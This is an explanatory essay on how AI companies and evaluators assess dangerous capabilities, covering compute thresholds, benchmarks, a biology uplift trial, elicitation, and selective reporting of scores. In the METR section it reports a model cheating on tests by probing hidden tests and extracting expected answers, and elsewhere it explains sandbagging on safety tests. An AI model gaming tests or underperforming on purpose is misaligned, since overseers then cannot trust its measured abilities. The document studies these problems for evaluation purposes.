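An AI company often has to judge a kind of harm that has never happened. Before it releases a model (a trained AI system), it may need to know whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A certifier with little data on one fish stock can at least look at what happened to other stocks, but the company has no past cases to learn from, and a newer model may replace this one within months. Companies and regulators therefore rely heavily on quick tests and use slower studies to check some of the results.

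| Method | What it measures | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | How much calculation went into training the model | Screen |
| Automated benchmark | How many of a fixed set of questions or tasks the model gets right | Screen |
| Expert testing | What specialists can get the model to do in a few hours or days | Detail |
| Human uplift trial | How much better people do a task with the model than without it | Detail |
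| Quantitative risk model | How likely the harm is and how large it would be | Detail |

Only a risk model is a full detailed analysis. Expert testing and uplift trials supply some of the figures it needs.

### Compute and benchmarks as screens

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (simple calculations). The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

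For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same tokens would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations and put it over the threshold, though the two models would probably be about equally dangerous.

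Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They still recommend it as a first filter, because a company can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts, when there is no model to test. They advise against using it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

False negatives are the main worry with this filter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A model below the compute threshold could therefore be more capable than an older one above it. If regulators require tests only above the threshold, they may never find out, just as a fisheries agency learns little about the species that PSA has cleared. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes using a compute threshold to decide which advanced AI models need a licence,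 and lists the threshold's possible inadequacy among the proposal's five main challenges.

Benchmarks are more directly related to the danger, since they test what a model can do, but they can still test the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* describes a liquid medicine for throat infections that an American company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory cleared it after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A benchmark can likewise measure accurately how well a model answers biology questions without showing whether the answers would help anyone in a laboratory.

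### From test scores to decisions

Companies use capability thresholds to connect test results to action. These are levels of ability at which companies have said they will add stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It then defines the ability that would make this harm significantly more likely and picks tests that could indicate when a model has it. An internal group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

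The framework's April 2025 version has two thresholds in each area. Here they are for biology and cybersecurity, slightly simplified:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
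| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
| What OpenAI has to do | Secure the model, and have strong safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

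Unlike MSC's scoring scale, OpenAI's thresholds have no pass mark. They concern help with real attacks, while most of the quick tests consist of questions or short exercises. Nobody knows which test score corresponds to "meaningful help", so a person has to make that judgement.

OpenAI runs automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and has experts do "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. This is a sensible way to combine a screen with detailed work, and fisheries agencies have done too little of it with PSA. How well it works depends on whether the detailed studies can give a clear answer.

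### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, using a common research virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

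The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

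The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would have required more than 600 people.

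The main result leaves much uncertainty about whether AI makes a difference. Given that nine people finished, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the odds. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a 29% chance.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it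 deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. But it uses much more of the data and makes a very large effect on the typical task look unlikely for these models and users.

### Why the benchmarks looked more alarming

Models of that period did very well on benchmarks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to match each expert's specialism. They also studied 57 novices, using several of the models from the laboratory trial. On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

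Both studies can be right, because they measured different abilities. A correct answer is enough to score a point on a benchmark, but a novice in the laboratory also has to keep cells free of contamination, recognise when they look unhealthy, and notice when the advice is wrong. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show what a technique looks like.

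The models also gave some poor advice. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have caught these mistakes.

Another possible reason is weak elicitation, meaning users did not bring out the models' full ability. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices must have been rejecting good answers or asking poor questions. But in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

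The trial is therefore evidence against reading a high benchmark score as proof that novices can do the physical work, though it doesn't refute the benchmarks themselves. An assessor who had read a high score that way would have expected a much larger effect.

The result also doesn't show that later models are safe. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the last session. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may become better at using them. A real attacker could also have more training, more time or specialised software. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No similar laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

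### Rating a model as dangerous without proof

The trial was still going on when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, on 17 July 2025. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High. It applied the High safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

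The test results gave some support to each rating. ChatGPT agent did better than the average person tested on a set of virology problems, but worse than the median expert at fixing faulty laboratory instructions. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They found that it could save a trained user days of research, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

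OpenAI also considered how its models had improved over time. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. If the company had compared each model only with the one before, it might never have found an improvement large enough to justify a new rating, even after many small improvements had added up.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary rating in August. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the approach to other developers.

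The decision resembles the precautionary default in PSA, because in both cases a lack of information does not lead to a favourable score. But the fisheries default is automatic, and anyone can check whether an assessor has applied it. OpenAI's rating was a judgement about the whole system, and the company has no published rule for how close to the threshold the evidence must come. Another developer could decide from the same results that no precaution was necessary.

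OpenAI was also missing a different kind of information. An assessor who gives a fish a 3 for age at maturity has no measurement of that age. OpenAI had plenty of test scores but did not know how they related to harm, and running more tests of the same kind would not have shown how.

Patrick and colleagues' objection to the fisheries default applies here too. The label "High" does not show whether a company has demonstrated the danger or only suspects it. OpenAI explained this in the text, but other people can easily leave out the explanation when they repeat the label. A separate grade for the strength of the evidence, like the one in the US version of PSA, would solve the problem.

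Whether the precaution makes sense depends on the costs. Suppose safeguards on a harmless model cost $100 million because they also block legitimate research. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without them adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. By the earlier formula, safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 9% (100 ÷ 1,100). If the added chance of disaster were 10%, this threshold would fall to 1%. In either case, a company that waited for definitive evidence would wait too long.

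Precaution is more disruptive at the Critical level, where OpenAI would have to halt development. A company that could not rule out that a model had reached that level could pause the riskiest work while it tested further. A pause of a few weeks that proved unnecessary would usually be much less disruptive than an open-ended halt.

### Why a low score clears less than a high score warns

Tests of dangerous AI abilities meet few of the conditions described earlier for replacing a detailed analysis. Those conditions include that the test has been validated on similar cases and that the harm from a missed danger would be tolerable.

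Quick tests become less useful as models improve, because a test that every new model passes no longer helps an assessor tell them apart. The average human score was 40% on the virology problems that OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent. Every model in the comparison scored higher, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Harder questions can distinguish models again for a while. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, chose ten literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four of them, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. This suggests an improvement, but ten questions are too few to measure it well.

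Detailed studies also lag behind new models. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the final session, when the models they had tested were no longer the latest. A company can't use a trial like theirs to decide whether to release a particular model unless it is willing to wait. Such a trial is more useful for calibrating benchmarks, because it shows how much practical help came from models with known scores. There has been only one so far, but several, each with a new generation of models, could show whether higher scores lead to more help.

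A low score can also depend on how much help the model gets. For the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its models on a simulated attack against the network of a small online shop. None completed it alone or with hints, but they completed it reliably when testers supplied part of the code for the solution. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity. That rating may well have been correct, but an attacker who already had some of the code could get further with the model than its unaided result suggests.

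Weak elicitation makes a low score less reliable, and it affects a high score less. Suppose (with invented numbers) that half of all new models have a dangerous ability. With good elicitation, a test flags 95% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the testers bring out the ability only 60% of the time, and the test misses it whenever they fail, the test flags only 57% of the models that have it.

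| | Chance of the ability after a high score | Chance of the ability after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 90% | 5% |
| Weak elicitation | 85% | 32% |

A high score is nearly as strong a warning as before, but a low score is now poor evidence of safety, since almost a third of the models that get one have the ability. For this reason, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and notes that more training, better prompts or longer runs could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

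Even careful testers can fail to get a model's best work. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on two sets of biology questions, the system apparently changed. At first it searched the web and worked through long chains of steps, but later it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below those of the older o3. SecureBio noticed because it was running the tests by hand. In an automated test, the result might have looked like a real lack of ability.

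A model could also perform worse in a safety test than in ordinary use, which researchers call sandbagging when the model does so strategically. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond by looking for an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The second response is close to the precautionary default.

A high score can also overstate the risk. If a model can search the internet during a test, it may find the answers there and appear to have an ability that it lacks. The laboratory trial also showed that a model can have the tested ability without giving a novice much practical help. A high score is therefore a good reason to add safeguards and investigate further, but it does not show that an attack has become likely.

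The hardest condition to meet is validation against outcomes. FIRST could check its predictions against thousands of software flaws that attackers had exploited. Nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks carried out with AI help. If a company adds safeguards to a model and no attack follows, the company can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless anyway. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as a trial with a safe virus, and debate how well these represent the real danger.

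Until that changes, a company should treat a low score as a temporary result for one version of a model, tested in a particular way. The company can use the score to decide when to test again, and should retest sooner if it gives the model new tools.

### The debate over numerical risk estimates

If test scores are hard to interpret, a company could try to estimate the risk directly. Other industries do this routinely. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company could similarly set a limit on how much a release may increase the yearly chance of a major attack. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold.

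Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these thresholds concern the harm people care about. A capability threshold can be too strict if few people want to misuse the ability, or too lenient if society has no defences against it. Numbers also let a company compare different kinds of risk. Without them, it could spend heavily on a small cyber risk and neglect a larger biological one. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

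The main argument against detailed risk analyses is that nobody can yet make the estimates reliably. Suppose an attack has to succeed at five separate steps, and experts put the chance of each at 30%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.24%. If every estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.008% to 8%. The errors might partly cancel out, but they might not if the same experts made all five estimates. An AI company also can't fill the gaps alone, because although it knows what its model can do, governments know more about who might want to misuse it.

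It is easier to estimate by what factor a model multiplies the risk than how large the risk is. In this example, a model that makes one of the steps 1.4 times as likely makes the whole attack 1.4 times as likely, whatever the chances of the other steps. But Koessler and colleagues point out that the absolute increase is what counts. A 40% increase adds about three percentage points to a risk of 8%, but almost nothing to a risk of 0.008%. The decision therefore depends on figures that this kind of trial can't provide, even if it measures the 1.4.

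Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, as capital rules did for the German banks. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate each step, so that nobody can easily aim for a convenient total. They also suggest that regulators check the estimates, which would require regulators to have considerable expertise.

Even a perfect risk estimate would not determine how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues found that limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. People also disagree about what to compare a new model with. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to that from competitors' models, each may find its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

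Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. This seems right for now, because an estimate with a thousandfold range is too imprecise to base a pass-or-fail limit on. Working through the estimate is still useful, since it requires a company to say how it thinks the harm would happen and can show which missing fact matters most.

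### Current practice and safety margins

Companies had not gone even that far by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria, with overall scores from 8% to 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that outsiders could check. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors.

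These scores measure what the policies promise, and a company's practice could be better or worse. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a company that thinks numerical limits are premature for AI will tend to score badly. But Stelling and colleagues would also have given credit for a measurable condition stated in words, and most companies had not set one of those either.

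European law is pushing companies to be more specific. They can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires a written safety framework. Under the code, they define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decide whether each risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has published an example framework in which companies also estimate when their models will reach higher tiers. These tiers are closer to capability thresholds than to the aviation limit.

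The code also requires a safety margin, so a company must act before its model reaches the level it considers dangerous. The margin has to allow for the limits of the company's tests, including weak elicitation, and for uncertainty about how well its safeguards work. Another reason for the margin, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

Suppose a company had good evidence that a model scoring 80 on some benchmark could give a novice dangerous help. If better elicitation might add 10 points, and the company expects updates to add another 5 before the next full test, it should require safeguards at scores of 65 and above. If it tested more often or elicited better, it could use a smaller margin, so the rule would reward good testing just as the fisheries default rewards research.

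The figure of 80 is hard to justify because nobody has established which benchmark score is dangerous. The safety factor in the TTC starts from doses that caused no harm in animals, and AI companies have no equivalent starting point. The laboratory trial is the best evidence so far, and it found at most a modest benefit from models that already outscored most experts. The dangerous score may be higher than those models reached, or the benchmark may measure the wrong ability, in which case no safety margin on the score would be enough.

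Researchers have not settled how to do better. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, from planning to reducing the risk. They attribute some to a lack of scientific agreement, others to conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and the rest to companies failing to do what experts already agree on. More research could help with the first kind, and companies could act on some of the last kind now. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

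## How can the choice of test change what is reported about an AI system?

If a company has not said in advance which results it would find unacceptable, it can choose among tests and decide which scores to emphasise. A fishery always wants a passing score, but an AI company may want a high capability score when it sells a model and a low one when it decides whether the model needs expensive safeguards.

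Reporting a model's highest score can mislead customers, but it can also make a safety decision more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives the highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results. Anthropic also used maximum scores when it assessed the dangers of Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says that many of the results come from whichever version scored highest during training. This makes the company less likely to underrate a dangerous ability.

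### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) got three very different estimates of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from one set of tests. The 50% time horizon is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

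METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
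|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length then gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the figure for 16-hour tasks to 65%, the time horizon rises to about 150 hours, although the model has not attempted any task nearly that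 long.

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. It can also overstate that ability if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success partly measures how well the model can fool a test, which is useful for security but not for a customer who wants working software.

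METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It also judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This may well be right, but the time horizon did little to support it.

METR avoided method shopping by publishing all three estimates and identifying its standard method, so readers can see that it did not pick 11.3 hours specially for Sol. OpenAI would be method shopping if it quoted 270 hours to customers and 11.3 hours to a regulator. The choice of estimate would also change how Sol ranks against its rivals. The Decoder notes that METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so Sol could appear behind it at 11.3 hours or far ahead at 270.

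### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what information the model keeps between requests.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the test reports results for two harnesses:

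| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

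ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same simple interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Both measurements are reasonable, so neither score is more correct than the other.

OpenAI had argued for the adapter's settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), five weeks before Astra's launch. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use these settings, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what customers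 get.

This is a good reason to change the harness, and would have been even if the change had lowered the score. But OpenAI looked for a problem only because Sol's scores were so low. Checking only disappointing results raises scores on average, as it did for the fisheries assessor who looked for flaws only in failed assessments.

ARC Prize put both of Astra's scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, in the first line of its summary. OpenAI put 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its announcement and mentioned the harness only in a footnote. Its results table listed 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed the effect of a better model with that of a different harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the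 improvement is still very large, but it is 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI's table also gave 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to The Next Web, Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so Anthropic could advertise a very high score too. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison between Astra and Sol without mentioning the harnesses. By contrast, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gave both of Astra's scores on launch day and put the lower one first.

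If a safety decision depended on how well Astra handles unfamiliar problems, the 99.9% score would be more relevant. Any developer can use the features behind it, so someone trying to misuse the model probably could too. A company that advertised the higher score and then cited the lower one to justify weaker safeguards would be choosing whichever score suited each purpose. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it rated the model as Critical for cybersecurity in the same announcement that promoted Astra's scores.

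### Many private versions, one public score

Both of Astra's scores are public, but on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, developers have been able to test many versions of a model and leave most of the scores unpublished. Visitors to the site enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

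Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

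The size of the advantage is unclear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are hard to reconcile. In a live test, two identical copies of one of their own models scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

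LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. It also says that its rules for private tests have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can run such tests.

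LMArena is probably closer to the truth about how much luck can add to a score. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and had similar margins, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Voters prefer a model with a true 20-point lead only about 53% of the time, but in a crowded ranking 20 points could move a model past several rivals.

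New votes correct only for luck, so if the versions really differ, the developer can still gain an advantage by releasing the one that Arena voters like best. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will tune their models to the Arena without making them better at anything else. When Singh's team trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little at other tasks. LMArena replies that the related benchmark uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the Arena.

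Several of the researchers have a stake in the ranking because they work for Cohere, whose models appear in it. But their complaint about unpublished scores doesn't depend on the size of the gain. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena didn't address this complaint in its first public reply. He noted that hiding the other scores also deprives people of useful information about how consistently a developer builds good models.

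LMArena's updated policy of September 2025 still lets developers test several versions of a model privately, and LMArena shares those results only with them. If LMArena collected votes before a model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce most of the effect of luck on the score, but the policy does not require anyone to publish the scores of the other versions.

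### From automated tests to a staff survey

In a safety decision, a company that selected evidence to get the result it wanted would look for signs that its model is less capable. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to tell such selection from a reasonable change of method. The company had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which was the threshold for AI research in its safety policy.

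Anthropic had planned to rule this out with automated tests, since a model that failed simple research tasks could not do the whole job. But Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast with an experimental harness and 190 times as fast with the standard one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. On another set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Anthropic would have confidently ruled out the threshold if the score had been below 0.60.

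Passing these tests did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, which involves managing vague projects over weeks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

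Staff were worth asking because they had seen Opus 4.6 attempt real work. They described weaknesses that short tests can miss, such as trouble changing a plan when given new information. Anthropic also deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model. Its internal records supported the survey by showing the model failing at real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

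METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the staff survey was weak evidence. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50%", so an answer of "unlikely" could have meant 1% or 49%. The survey was small, and its introduction stated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The heading above the main question also referred to abilities that Anthropic did not expect to see. Because of its earlier trials, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

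Contacting only the five people who gave the less convenient answers could also have biased the result, because nobody checked whether the other eleven had understood the question. METR considered this a minor problem and saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold, so the count of 0 of 16 was not quite accurate.

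Anthropic had not set a pass mark for the survey. It expected that a model above the threshold would get "many" positive answers, but did not say whether five out of 16 would count as many. If it had decided beforehand to investigate further after at least four positive answers, the original answers would have met that condition. Anthropic could then have followed up with all 16 people and published both sets of answers.

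Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also criticises the reliance on a staff survey. He agrees with Anthropic's decision to release the model, but thinks the system for making such decisions has broken down and that other companies' systems are worse. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

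The change of evidence mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic already had the security measures that crossing the threshold would have required. Crossing it would also have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write reports to that standard for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its safeguards would not depend on the difficult judgement of whether a model had crossed the threshold. It also acknowledged that its case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

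Anthropic also changed a threshold in its biology tests. In one trial, experts used the model to help write instructions for making a difficult virus. Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes, out of a possible 18, as an important warning sign. It lowered this to 1.8, which it considered a better match for the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. The change favours the company, because a model must be much more helpful to trigger the warning. It did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical mistakes. But users of Opus 4.5, who had an extra day to work, had averaged 5.6, so a somewhat better model might have fallen below the old threshold.

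Anthropic has since used comparisons with its own stronger models as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged very low. Such comparisons can save a lot of work, but if Anthropic has underestimated the danger from the stronger model, it may repeat the mistake for every model it compares with that one.

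### Rules that limit the choice

A developer can prevent much of this trouble by naming the deciding test before seeing the results. METR's standard treatment of cheating serves this purpose, even though the resulting estimate for Sol was not robust. When a test is close to its limit, the developer should also name a replacement before testing the next model. For a survey, it would need to set in advance the exact questions, the people it will ask and the number of answers that would trigger stronger safeguards.

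Publishing all runs and settings would help when several tests are legitimate. ARC Prize has promised to report both harness results with clear labels, and its table for Astra includes the cost of each run. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. LMArena's 2025 policy has neither rule. Publishing every test from a model's development could make the important results hard to find, because developers also run tests to find bugs. It would be more practical for developers to declare the official runs beforehand, publish all of them, and say how many other versions they tried.

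Developers should also explain any substitution. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. Astra's score for hallucination, or making things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to explain any change to a published figure. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 in a dated list of corrections. For example, it lowered a web-search score from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers the model had reached in unintended ways.

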